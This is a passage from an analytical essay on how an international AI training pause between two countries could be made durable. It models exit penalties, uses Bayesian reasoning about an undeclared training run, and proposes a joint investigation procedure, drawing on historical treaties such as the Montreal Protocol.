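Now suppose either can leave but loses 5 by doing so, and that a partner that wanted to continue also loses 5. The chance that both still want the pause is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Signing is worth 0.49 × 10 − 0.21 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2.35, to each, so both sign, although the pause is more likely to end early than to last. Negotiators could increase the loss from leaving, for instance through a longer notice period or the withdrawal of trade benefits. With these numbers, both would still sign if the one leaving lost less than about 12.8.

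The best exit rule is therefore the one that makes leaving as hard as both governments will accept, which depends on how much each fears it will regret signing. Finke proposes four months' notice, which he notes is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers examined. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much harder to leave. It bound the main naval powers for about 14 years and required two years' notice. Japan gave notice just before the deadline for leaving at the first opportunity.

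Negotiators could also make some parts of an agreement harder to leave than others. A state that withdrew from the training limits might still have to admit inspectors for another year. Its rivals could then see what it was doing instead of having to assume the worst. Iran let inspectors keep most of their additional access for more than two and a half years after the United States left the nuclear deal, and for much of that time other governments knew fairly accurately how far Iran had exceeded the deal's limits.

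### An unauthorised run

Suppose countries A and B have kept to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for a year. A laboratory in B then uses 5,000 undeclared chips for 12 days, which at the speed assumed earlier is enough for about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An engineer tells A's inspectors. A has to decide whether B's government ordered the run, knowingly allowed it, or failed to prevent it.

Before the report, A thought it 80% likely that B's government sincerely wanted the pause. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of finding such a run in a given year if B's government is sincere and a 50% chance if it is not. A's estimate of B's sincerity should then fall to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10), or 44%. This is below the assurance game's threshold of two thirds, so A resumes training. B sees this and resumes too, even if its government knew nothing about the run.

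Suppose the agreement includes a 30-day procedure. B must shut down the chips within 48 hours and preserve the records. A joint team then finds out who paid for the chips and electricity, whether officials received the results, and whether anyone tried to hide the site after the discovery. It questions staff without their managers present. B must also place the model under joint seal and prosecute those responsible. A government that wanted the model would lose a lot by taking these steps, while one whose laboratory had defied it would lose much less.

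If a sincere government would satisfy the team 90% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time, the result changes A's decision:

| | No procedure | B satisfies the joint team | B does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's estimate that B is sincere | 44% | 78% | 9% |
| What A does | Resumes training | Keeps the pause and penalises the breach | Resumes training |
| What B's laboratory keeps | Its chips and model | Neither, unless it has hidden a copy | Possibly both |

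If B's government is sincere and A starts each year with its original estimate, the pause has a 59% chance of surviving this danger for five years without the procedure and a 95% chance with it. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds as long as a sincere government is much more likely than an insincere one to pass the test.

Something similar happened under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, emissions fell, and the treaty survived. The other members had little reason to think the government had ordered the production of an old refrigerant. An unauthorised training run would be harder to excuse, because B's government might badly want the result.

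The procedure also has two drawbacks for A. An insincere government would pass one time in five, and A would then keep pausing while B prepared its next run. The investigation also takes thirty days out of the time A has to respond. That matters little if A has a year, but late in a long pause it might have only five weeks. A would therefore need the right to prepare its own chips during the investigation, provided it did not start training. B would demand the same right, so each allegation, even a false one, would leave both countries readier to race.
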